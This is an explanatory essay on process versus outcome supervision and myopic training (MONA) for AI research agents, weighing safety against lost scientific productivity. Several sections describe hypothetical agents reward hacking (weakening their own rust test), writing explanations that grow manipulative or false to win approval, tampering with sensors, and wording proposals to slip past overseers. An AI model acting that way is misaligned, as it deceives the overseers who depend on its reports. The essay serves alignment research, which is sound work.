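# Does Supervising AI Research Step by Step Slow Down Science?

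## Process supervision, outcome supervision and myopic training

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of training an AI system to do tasks that take many steps. Outcome supervision gives the system feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives it feedback on the individual steps. Myopic training adds the restriction that each step gets credit only for its own reward, regardless of what happens later. Some AI safety researchers favor process supervision and myopic training because both could hold a very capable system to methods that people can follow. But a good research project may need a long investment before it shows results, or a bet that most experts would decline, and many projects hit dead ends along the way. It is not obvious that a supervisor who judges one step at a time would approve of any of this.

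### Reinforcement learning and credit

These methods belong mostly to reinforcement learning. An AI system, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. If the agent takes a hundred actions and receives a single reward at the end, the algorithm has to divide the credit among them, even though the reward doesn't show which ones mattered.

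Language models have made this problem larger. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit, reports that solving a hard competition math problem takes 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. An agent that browses the web or writes software takes 10 to 100 or more turns and often uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Developers increasingly rely on a single reward at the end, and the simplest algorithms give every token the same credit. One wrong command in the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of sound ones after it. Developers have tried scoring the steps instead. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) reports that the scoring models were prone to errors and could be gamed, and that interest declined once training on outcomes alone gave strong results.

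### One project under two kinds of supervision

An agent might be asked to find a coating that keeps a steel part from rusting in seawater. It picks five candidates from the published work and narrows them to two with a pilot experiment on small samples. It then coats a full-size part with the better of the two, but the coating peels off after three days. This suggests that adhesion is the problem, so the agent roughens the steel and applies the other coating, and this time the part survives.

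Under outcome supervision, somebody examines the finished part and gives a reward of 1 if it has survived and 0 if it has not, without having to read the survey. Under process supervision, an overseer scores the survey, the pilot and each full-size trial. The overseer is the person, model or combination of the two that judges the agent's steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formally defines process supervision as revealing the reward of every step and outcome supervision as revealing only the total.

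A step is whatever unit of work receives one judgment, and its size varies widely. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) both count one line of a written solution as a step. In the coating project, a step is an experiment that may last a week.

Many systems fall between process and outcome supervision. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, the developer of an AI research assistant, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A process-based literature review has steps that a person could check separately: find candidate papers, determine whether each addresses the question and whether it reports a randomized trial, discard the weak ones, and combine the rest. A mixed system might keep these steps but use ratings of its final answers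 to learn which search queries to use.

People cannot score every step of every attempt, so developers train models to do it. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a finished solution, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and trained a PRM on them. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. They used these scores to pick the best of many solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. This matters when people cite the paper as evidence about training agents.

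Correctness is also a poor guide to the value of a research step, so anyone who wants to score steps first has to decide what makes one good. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, and counted as a mistake any step after which it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step". By that rule, the coating that peeled off was a mistake because the agent had to abandon it and try another, but it also helped the project succeed.

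### Three separate choices

Discussions of process supervision often conflate three decisions: how finely the overseer gives feedback, whether later rewards reinforce earlier steps, and whether the agent needs permission before it acts.

Feedback can be more or less fine-grained. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a scheme in which the learner sees a label on every k-th step. Almost every step has a label when k is 1, and none does when k is as large as the number of steps, which leaves the learner with outcome supervision.

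Step-level feedback does not determine whether later rewards affect the training of earlier steps. In one of the training methods in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, but the algorithm credits each token with the sum of the scores from that point to the end, so early steps still get credit for later ones. In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues instead treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. They then trained the model to imitate the selected steps. Later success could not change which candidate was selected.

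Suppose an overseer scores each step of the coating project by what it visibly delivered, giving 0.6 to the survey, 0.5 to the pilot, 0.1 to the coating that peeled and 0.9 to the one that held. These numbers are invented, and no discount applies to later rewards.

| Step | Credit under outcome supervision | Credit from step scores when later rewards count | Credit from step scores under myopic training |
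|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Pilot experiment | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed trial | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Successful trial | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Real algorithms compare these credits with those of other attempts at the same task, so the absolute numbers matter little. But the failed trial earns almost nothing under myopic training and 1.0 when later rewards count, nearly all of it from the success that followed. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a mixed method that gives an early turn its own reward, such as one for search quality, plus part of the credit for the final outcome.

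Researchers usually cut the link to later rewards to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designer did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, focuses on hacks that need several steps. Suppose the agent in the coating project designs its own rust test during the pilot and makes the salt solution too weak to rust anything. Every later trial then succeeds, and ordinary training reinforces the weak test along with the agent's other choices. Scoring each step does not prevent this if the agent also gains from the later scores.

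David Lindner, one of the researchers behind *MONA*, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2025 that some people had once used "process supervision" for exactly this kind of myopic training, but that the term had since shifted towards step-level feedback that still trains the model to maximise the sum of the rewards. An experiment on process supervision in the newer sense may therefore have no bearing on myopia.

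Myopic training does not require small steps either. Lindner pointed out that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences is already nearly myopic, because it optimizes a single response, however long, and ignores the rest of the conversation. For a research agent, he suggested judging whether the approach is good after an hour of work instead of judging the final result after a day. Myopic training does, however, require a judgment on every step the agent is supposed to learn. If the only reward comes at the end of the project and no step can benefit from a later reward, then the survey, the pilot and the failed trial receive no reward whatever the agent does, and training can improve only the last step.

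The remaining choice is whether to require run-time approval, a rule that an agent may not carry out a step until the overseer permits it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability: an agent that does well on every test can still have to consult its user before each action, and the user may be another AI system. Developers could require an agent trained purely on outcomes to ask before every experiment, or let a myopically trained one run the whole coating project alone once its training was over. Approval during training takes up the overseer's time while the agent is learning, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it can take much longer than would be practical in real time. Run-time approval delays every project the agent does.

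### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible at each step:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here i is the current step and T is the last step. The state s_i is the situation the agent faces at step i, a_i is the action its policy chooses there, and r(s_i, a_i) is the immediate reward for that action. The sum runs over every later step j. 𝔼 is the expected value, an average over the ways the project might go from here. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 for the successful coating, three steps after the survey, adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the survey's credit.

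Setting γ to 0 removes the whole sum and leaves only the immediate reward. This is myopic optimization in its bare form, and a research agent could do little with it, since a literature survey produces nothing of value by itself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

The term r^I is the immediate reward, as before. The term r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the rest of the project. The method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The approval is non-myopic because it concerns the action's future effects, but the overseer has to give it without seeing them.

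The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards can reinforce the present action. It is zero for MONA (Farquhar and colleagues also count the present step, so they call it one) and covers the rest of the project in ordinary training. A developer can also choose a horizon in between, so that rewards from the next few steps count but later ones don't.

### Long plans from short-sighted training

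A myopically trained agent can still carry out a plan that takes months. The 0.1 for the failed trial in the table came from an overseer who looked only at what each step produced. An overseer who looks ahead judges the decision to run that trial before anyone knows that the coating will peel. If the trial seems likely either to work or to expose the weak spot, the overseer may give it an approval of 0.7, and the peeling does not later lower that score.

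Such an overseer rewards an action partly for its value of information, which is the expected gain from what the action teaches. Suppose one of two candidate coatings is worth 100, the other is worth nothing, and a researcher has a 50% chance of choosing the right one. A test that raises that chance to 90% has a value of information of 40, even if the test itself produces nothing usable.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's policy is optimal if the approval for each step equals the total reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect after it. An optimal policy maximizes the immediate reward plus the best attainable future reward at each step, and it makes no difference whether the estimate of future reward comes from the training algorithm or from the overseer. No real overseer can predict future reward perfectly, so how much performance a myopic agent loses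 depends largely on how good the overseer's forecasts are, and on whether the overseer gives credit for learning as well as for results.

The overseer also doesn't have to come up with the plan. The agent can propose one and argue for it before the overseer gives a score, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for the agent to win approval for a single bad step. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and he expects an agent trained on his judgments could become a better researcher than he is.

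### What a productivity cost would be

The productivity loss from a form of supervision is the scientific output lost by using it instead of the best alternative. An agent may complete fewer successful projects because it has learned to avoid lines of work that its overseer undervalues. It may also reach the same results later, because each experiment waits for permission or because good approval takes so much effort to produce. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources of approval during training.

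Or the agent may produce as many results as before but fewer surprising ones, a loss that a count of papers or solved problems could miss. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder. An overseer who made the same mistake would have given the move a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even if they could not tell why it was the best one. An overseer only has to recognize a good idea, and researchers can measure how often overseers do that in science.

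The agent with the highest measured reward is not always the best alternative, so a fair comparison counts valid results. For example, an agent that weakens its own rust test reports more successes than an honest one but finds fewer working coatings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two-step language tasks and a toy grid world, and Lindner said in 2025 that the trade-off between safety and performance was still an open question that needed a more realistic setting. Other evidence is therefore needed to estimate how much productivity would be lost by supervising AI research step by step, and how much of that loss would come from fine-grained feedback, a short horizon or waiting for permission. Theory can work out what a short-sighted agent loses when it has to explore. Mathematics offers the cleanest comparisons of step-level and outcome feedback, because answers are easy to check,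 but a math problem seldom calls for an experiment that might fail. Trials of AI research agents are closer to the real task but harder to interpret. Measurements of how well experts and models predict research results also help in estimating the loss, because a myopic agent depends on its overseer's foresight. Agencies that fund human scientists have long faced a similar choice between approving a project stage by stage and backing a researcher for years before judging the results.

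## The case for process-based systems

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for process-based systems, which break a task into parts people can understand and are supervised on the reasoning in each part. They said process supervision can train AI for tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time, and that an AI that isn't rewarded for outcomes has no reason to game a measure of them. They also thought the choice of design was urgent. Developers find it hard to change a design once they have built their systems around it, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expected outcome-based designs to be much harder to abandon than process-based ones. The design of the most powerful systems was still undecided in 2022, so they wanted to develop process-based systems before developers settled on one.

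If advocates of process-based systems are right that some fields lack outcomes to learn from, process supervision would increase scientific output in those fields, because an agent supervised only on outcomes would have nothing to learn from.

### Research whose outcomes come too late

Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind tasks such as predicting the long-term effects of vaccines, making policy, and doing theoretical or AI alignment research, for which outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect. An AI designed to keep people watching videos, by contrast, gets feedback within minutes. They worried that AI would become very good at such tasks while remaining a poor guide to decisions whose effects take decades to appear. Ought gave this concern as its reason for generally not training Elicit, its research assistant, end to end on outcome data.

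People often trust work before they see its result. Stuhlmüller and Byun point to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the magnetic polarity recorded in iron-bearing minerals in the surrounding sediment, though nobody can go back to check. In both cases, trust also depended on earlier outcomes, because engineers had tested the telescope's parts and geologists had checked the polarity record against other ways of dating rock. An overseer in a field without such smaller successes would have much less reason to trust a step that looked sound.

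Outcomes in drug development arrive very late. In *How AI will change Pharma R&D* (2026), Elicit, by then a separate company, considers the choice of a drug target, the molecule in the body that a drug should act on. A wrong target looks right until a mid-stage clinical trial, three to five years and several hundred million dollars later. Elicit concludes that being correct here means having followed a process that one would expect in advance to find the right answer. An agent can learn from feedback on its process while the outcome is still unknown. However, if a wrong target looks right to the company, it probably looks right to the overseer too, who will then approve the steps that led to it. The quality of the training signal is therefore limited by how well the overseer can tell sound work from work that only looks sound.

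### A literature review in pieces

Stuhlmüller and Byun break a literature review into steps, using the example of somebody deciding whether to take iron supplements. Before searching, the reviewer establishes which kind of iron and which benefits the person is asking about, and how the answer will affect the decision. The reviewer then keeps only papers that studied a similar question in similar people, are randomized trials or meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials), and have an acceptably low risk of bias. If no paper meets these criteria, the reviewer relaxes the original question and searches again.

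The screening questions suit process supervision well. Anyone who has read a paper can tell whether it reports a randomized trial without knowing about the rest of the review. If the search returns 40 papers, the system makes 120 judgments, three per paper. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, a paper that belongs in the review passes all three questions about 94% of the time. With ten such papers and independent errors, the chance of losing at least one is roughly 45%. That is a real drawback, but an overseer can find the mistake by rereading a single paper, and can train the system on it.

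Other steps are harder to judge alone. Whether to relax the question depends on what the search has missed and what the person could still use. No step in this recipe looks for trials that went unpublished because they found no benefit, so a system could do every step well and still overrate the supplements. If outcomes were available, training on them would penalize that error even if nobody knew its cause, but under process supervision somebody has to notice the missing step. Stuhlmüller and Byun say the recipe is far from great. A reader replying to their essay objected that people do not yet have the right processes for models to follow, and that prescribing them could limit a model's creativity.

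The designer doesn't have to divide the task by hand, though. Stuhlmüller and Byun treat dividing a task as another short task, which the system can learn from human examples and feedback. They call the general approach of reducing a long task to short ones that each make sense independently "factored cognition." Letting the system divide tasks makes the method more flexible, but the overseer must then judge whether it has divided them well. This is easier for a systematic review, because many people know what a good one looks like. In an open theoretical problem, finding the right subproblems may take most of the effort, and researchers often learn that they chose badly only after months of trying. So the claim that process supervision makes new kinds of research trainable is most convincing for research with established methods.

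### Between process and outcome

The same essay describes MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi without human games or built-in rules, as an example of outcome-based design. One of its neural networks represents the position, another predicts how the position will change, and a third evaluates it and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to maximize reward, so the network that seems to model the game need not represent anything a player would recognize.

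Their example of a business adviser shows how the same job could fall anywhere on the spectrum. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns which product launches and hires look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has examined them with AI tools. A mixed adviser starts with the supervisor's judgment and uses predicted long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good.

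A research agent could work in the same mixed way, with the overseer ruling out bad experiments and a model trained on past results choosing among the rest. This would recover some of the output lost to the overseer's poor forecasts, since the overseer would only have to identify reasonable experiments, not the best one. Good experiments that the overseer rejected would still be lost. The prediction model would also reintroduce a measure that the agent could learn to game, though only among approved experiments.

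### Approval-directed agents

The safety argument starts from the fact that outcome measures capture how good things seem, which can differ from how good they are. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough AI trained on such measures will eventually raise its scores by whatever means is easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. They want people to understand each component's role and have reason to think it will perform that role well. But an overseer's approval is also a measure, and an agent can learn to win approval it doesn't deserve. The argument therefore holds only if approval is safer to optimize than results.

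Stuhlmüller and Byun give most of the credit for their ideas to Jonathan Uesato, who ran the math experiments with Kushman and colleagues, and to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Since Arthur doesn't choose actions for their results, when he plays chess he makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the ones that win.

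Christiano writes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, since an action has to look good to both. He suggests several ways to raise this limit. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude with assistants, powerful computers and far more time to think than would be practical. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate the program's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move, and the program could then play much better than he does. Arthur could also help to design a better overseer, or become the overseer of a stronger successor.

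The chess suggestion matters for research because an overseer may recognize a good way to search for answers without recognizing the right answer. A scientist who would dismiss a strange new hypothesis might still approve of the procedure that led to it. Whether this helps an agent depends on which steps the overseer judges.

How the overseer, Hugh, uses the rating scale also matters. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh should penalize a collapse much more than excessive caution.

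In research, the same mistake would discourage long shots. Suppose one experiment has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 and otherwise yields nothing, while another reliably yields a result worth 1. An overseer who gives the top rating to whichever experiment is more likely to come out ahead will favor the second, although the first is worth five times as much on average. An overseer who rates experiments by their expected value will favor the first. Step-by-step approval therefore need not make an agent timid if the overseer chooses the rating scale carefully.

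Christiano also thought approval-directed agents would fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, became apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, would do half-hearted work, whereas an agent with the wrong goal might actively hide the problem. Half-hearted work is safer, but obviously less productive. One of Christiano's main concerns was whether such an agent would be as useful as one that pursues goals, or whether it would need an extremely powerful overseer, though he was "cautiously optimistic".

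### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version that requires much less insight into the agent's reasoning. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), he describes an AI that is asked for a plan and rewarded if the plan makes sense and looks good to people, regardless of how well it works out. The agent therefore gains nothing in training from manipulating the wider world. Karnofsky thinks this greatly reduces a major source of risk, because the only thing left for the agent to manipulate is the relatively simple process of a person reading and approving the plan.

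Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first took this for a proposal to limit hidden reasoning, until a long exchange with Karnofsky corrected him. His *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) describes how the training would work. The agent thinks inside a closed environment, perhaps with a stored copy of the internet but with no way to contact people or affect the outside world. It would be acceptable for the agent to brainstorm there for five hours without any human ever seeing its thinking. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. In a small fraction of cases, the developers pause before the step happens, judge how reasonable it looks, and use that judgment to adjust only the thinking since the previous step. Otherwise, the agent can carry out the step and continue.

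Stuhlmüller and Byun, by contrast, want to limit how much computing happens out of sight, so that people know what each component is doing. The two versions would probably affect research differently. Under Ought's, a long derivation has to come in pieces that people can follow. Under Karnofsky's, an agent could spend hours on a derivation in its own notation, as long as the experiment it finally proposed made sense to the overseer. That leaves more room for unfamiliar ideas but gives up much of the understanding that Ought hoped to gain. Karnofsky's version is also a form of myopic training, while Ought's emphasis on understandable parts isn't necessarily. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version avoids rewarding harmful actions in the outside world, but expects it to leave a very capable agent unable to accomplish much.

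### Whether early choices lock in

The case for acting early depends on how stable each design is. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe how a process-based system can turn into an outcome-based one. Its developers start with meaningful components, measure the performance of the whole, and adjust all the components to improve it. The score rises, but soon nobody can interpret the components separately. They concede that such end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, so they accept that process supervision reduces productivity where a good metric exists.

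They also concede that the history of machine learning favors outcome-based systems. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and systems trained end to end replaced them. The structured systems performed much worse, and nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. Researchers call this the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

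Stuhlmüller and Byun nevertheless thought that a process-based system might protect itself. If one component proposed a change that improved results but made the system harder to understand, another would reject it for breaking the rule that every part must have a clear role. They admitted that this was a weaker source of stability than the pull towards outcomes. A reader replied that their argument did not explain why the people running the system would adopt such a rule despite strong pressure to optimize for results. The reader suggested economics as a better reason for process-based systems to last. For example, a company building a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, and share the cost of training them with many other users.

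As the reader expected, developers have since come to rely increasingly on a single reward at the end of a task, according to Zhang's 2026 survey. This supports the claim that process-based training is hard to sustain. It doesn't yet show that outcome-based training is hard to leave, because no leading developer has seriously tried. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that if advanced AI caused trouble, people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided that somebody had already worked out how, so they did not need every system to stay purely process-based.

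### What Elicit does now

Stuhlmüller and Byun later founded Elicit as a company. In October 2023, Elicit said that it was built using process supervision, and it bet that demonstrations, regulation and argument would make process-based systems dominant. By January 2025, when models trained on outcomes were improving rapidly in math and code, its position was more mixed. Elicit's *Against RL* called reinforcement learning a possible dead end for safe superintelligence but granted that it had "many wins left". It added that any replacement would need ways to turn more computing power into better answers and to find surprising ones like Move 37.

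*Against RL* also makes a productivity argument that the 2022 essay lacked. When a new product feature fails, a developer can learn a great deal from that one case by asking whether the cause was poor design, slow performance or a lack of demand. Reinforcement learning extracts little from each result, which matters much more when every attempt is a real experiment than when an AI can run millions of simulated attempts. Under this argument, an agent should still look at outcomes but reason about their causes before changing its behavior.

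In *What's going on in AI?* (2026), Elicit reports that AI is progressing much faster on tasks that are easy to verify, and does not expect this to change quickly. The company now tries to make hard-to-verify tasks easy to verify, using techniques such as process supervision, breaking up tasks and checking where claims came from. Its first large market is health economics, where drug companies estimate how cost-effective their products are, and about 30% of the 20 largest have signed agreements with it. This is commercial evidence that step-by-step checking can be useful where outcomes are scarce. It is weaker evidence for training models step by step, since Elicit has compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for its data extraction and reports, and checking such models' work can help whether or not they were trained that way.

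Elicit has also begun to test whether its approach improves decisions. In August 2026 it introduced *BioDecisionBench*, a set of 40 tasks, from choosing a drug target to designing a clinical trial, based on 26 past failures of reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit reported that its own research agent had achieved the best results so far. Because these failures are already known, Elicit can draw on hindsight that nobody has when choosing a target for a new drug.

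## The argument that step-by-step approval would stall research

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023, retitled in 2025), Steven Byrnes questions Karnofsky's version of process supervision by comparing two companies. One trains its AI by approving steps, and the other does whatever makes its AI most powerful. The resulting gap in power is the "alignment tax" of step-by-step approval. He thinks this tax could be infinite for very advanced systems, meaning the agent couldn't do anything significant.

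Byrnes limits this claim in two ways. He thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which were not very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. That exception shrinks as agents improve. He is also describing a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks a human brain does, using reinforcement learning and a model of the world to plan, so his argument may not apply to language models. If the argument holds at all, it applies to MONA, because MONA's senior author, Rohin Shah, confirmed to Byrnes in January 2025 that it was the same idea.

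### An agent indifferent to its project

To show how strange such an agent would be, Byrnes describes an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before she presses Send. She expects her boss to then meet her at the Pearly Gates, judge whether sending the email would have been right for the project, and send her to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, but she believes the same thing about the next email. Real employees can be lazy or indifferent to their company's goals, but they know they will see the boss next week and somebody may answer the email. Such consequences affect the myopic agent's choices only insofar as its overseer foresees them. Studies of closely managed scientists may therefore underestimate how much myopic training would slow research, because a scientist who has to justify every purchase usually still wants the experiment to work.

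The agent's indifference makes the overseer's job much harder. If an agent is trying to make the project succeed, the overseer only has to check that its proposals are sensible. Byrnes's overseer must pick out the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand or a million similar ones, because nothing else in training favors it.

Suppose an overseer approves 95% of useful proposals and 5% of useless ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is useful, only about 2% of the approved proposals will be useful. If half of all proposals are useful, 95% of the approved ones will be. The result therefore depends heavily on what the agent would propose before anyone trains it on approval. Language models learn from text by people who were trying to get things done, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model can plan by imitating such people even if its training never rewards planning. A research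 agent built on a language model would therefore start much closer to the second case. Heavy training on approval could still push it towards the first, as it discovers more proposals that look useful but aren't.

Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that the agent would be completely indifferent. He expects it to acquire some preferences about the more distant future, because thinking about the future helps it predict what the overseer will approve. He considers this a danger, and his estimate of the tax assumes that it doesn't happen. An agent that cared somewhat about how its project turned out would probably do better research, but this departure from myopia would also reduce the safety benefit.

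### Knowledge the overseer lacks

The first loss comes from steps that only make sense to someone who has followed the project. In Byrnes's example, an agent designing an airplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the overseer can't know that without understanding the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy and aerospace engineering. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the overseer had run it personally, unless each audit means redoing much of the work.

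The agent could explain itself, though. It could write that its estimate of metal fatigue depends on the hardness of the bolts, and that the supplier's data sheet omits this. The overseer could check both claims without redesigning the airplane. But the agent writes its explanation to win approval. Byrnes expects such explanations to become more elaborate during training, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseer can't check them. Explanations therefore solve the problem only for steps whose reasons the overseer can verify.

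AI assistants could extend what the overseer can verify, for instance by reading the whole project record. One commenter on the MONA researchers' forum post suggested having AI debaters argue about which of two next steps is better until a human rater is convinced. A debater might point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier. The commenter also wanted raters to mark down a correct leap that they couldn't follow, and to favor reaching the same conclusion in several smaller steps. Smaller steps would keep the overseer informed, but they would slow the agent down most where its understanding was furthest ahead of the overseer's.

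Developers can also spend a long time on each judgment, because they audit only a small fraction of the steps. In a project with 2,000 steps, auditing 1% would mean 20 judgments, and a team could spend a week on each. That would give the team much of the context it would otherwise lack, though the total work grows quickly if training requires hundreds of projects.

A theorem in the MONA paper appears to rule out an infinite tax. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent does at least as well as a given expert if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would collect, on average, from there on. At each step, the agent chooses the action that leaves the expert in the best position, so it can outperform the expert. But the theorem assumes that the approval reflects the true state of the project. The overseer in the airplane example doesn't know that state, and the proof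 doesn't show how much an agent loses when approval comes from somebody who has missed most of the work.

The further reply that plans are easier to judge than to devise is convincing for a proof, which can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. But anyone could write the bolt email, and few people outside the project could tell whether it mattered. Another commenter on the forum post argued that when an idea is harder to judge than to have, the agent contributes nothing, because the evaluator is in effect working alone.

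### Questions the agent may not need to ask

The second loss concerns steps taken for what the agent can learn from them. Byrnes imagines an agent trying to make a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The agent reports that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. The overseer can't tell whether the agent is really unsure or already knows the answer and proposes the purchase only because careful checking looks good.

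The overseer could ask whether a person in the agent's position would be uncertain, but the overseer and the agent know different things. The agent knows the project's history, while the overseer has more time to think about this step and a lifetime of other experience. Byrnes concludes that approval can only produce an agent that seeks information the overseer thinks is useful, whereas good research requires an agent that seeks the information it lacks.

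The size of the loss depends on the price of the information. Suppose the overseer believes that such an agent is really uncertain 30% of the time. If the standard would be worth $2,000 to an uncertain agent, its expected value is $600 and the overseer should approve the purchase. The project then loses only $225 whenever the agent already knew the answer. But if an experiment costs $100,000 and would be worth $200,000 to an uncertain agent, its expected value is only $60,000. The overseer should refuse it, even though the agent will sometimes really need it. The problem therefore mainly affects expensive experiments, which are common in science. Byrnes notes that developers could reward honest reports if they could read the agent's uncertainty from its internal workings, but his argument assumes that they can't.

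Making the step larger avoids part of the problem. If the step is "work out the legal intensity limit and justify it", the agent can buy the standard, read it and use it before anyone scores its work. It has a reason to look up what it doesn't know, because what it learns improves the result the overseer sees. This departs from Byrnes's version, in which training never rewards thinking for the later effects of a real-world action. MONA is more flexible, but Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. They expect this limit to be a strong constraint for strongly superhuman agents, the ones Byrnes is worried about, though a weak agent could have long steps. Larger steps therefore solve the problem for a quick lookup or a short pilot, but not for a year-long measurement whose value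 becomes clear only in the next experiment.

### Move 37

The third loss is of steps that are good for reasons no human sees. Byrnes, like the MONA paper, uses AlphaGo's Move 37 as his example, and quotes expert players who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing as AlphaGo did. A supervisor who approves only steps that make sense to them prevents the agent from using any insight about the world that the supervisor lacks. Byrnes thinks long, AI-assisted audits would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

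Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA might never find such a move, but they defend the tradeoff by arguing that Go differs from most other work. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery, or it may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and people can't always tell which. Training that rules out both prevents some discoveries and some false results. Only the lost discoveries make a research agent less productive.

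The restriction is also looser than it sounds. In their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish strategies that make sense to humans from strategies that a human would use. An agent can find a new idea and explain why it would work, whereas AlphaGo couldn't explain its moves in words. An agent can also carry out familiar strategies faster and at a larger scale than people can.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in research than in Go. A player can't take a move back, but a scientist can often try a strange idea on a small scale. An overseer who thinks a hypothesis is probably wrong can still approve a small test of it, and the result may change the overseer's mind before the next step. Step-by-step approval would still block ideas that look wrong, can't be explained convincingly and can't be tested on a small scale. An overseer with the full record of the project and unlimited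 time would still reject them, so this problem is the hardest of the three to answer. Its size depends on how many important discoveries fit that description.

### Training and run-time approval

All three arguments are about training. In Byrnes's version, the agent acts on its own whenever nobody is auditing it, so his objection isn't that it has to wait for permission. Run-time approval mostly avoids the first two losses if developers have trained the agent on outcomes. Such an agent has learned to make projects succeed, so it will propose the bolt email if the answer matters and buy the safety standard if it needs to. The overseer only has to stop bad proposals, not find the one good proposal in a thousand.

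Under run-time approval, an agent trained on outcomes could discover a step like Move 37, but an overseer who thought it was a blunder would still forbid it. If the agent's training includes the overseer's vetoes, it might also learn to word its proposals so that they get approved.

Run-time approval also causes delay, which Byrnes's argument leaves out. If an agent proposes 40 steps a day and each decision takes 15 minutes, the overseer needs ten hours a day to review them. Spending a week studying a single step is a plausible answer to Byrnes during training, but it would halt a running project. The overseer would have to let routine steps through and save careful review for expensive or dangerous ones.

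### Useless or merely inefficient

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a similar worry in a comment on the forum post by Farquhar and colleagues. He imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions. Three models would use 10,000 tokens to debate each action, with one arguing for it, one arguing against it and one judging. He suspected that the agent would learn to take actions that impressed the judge but accomplished nothing.

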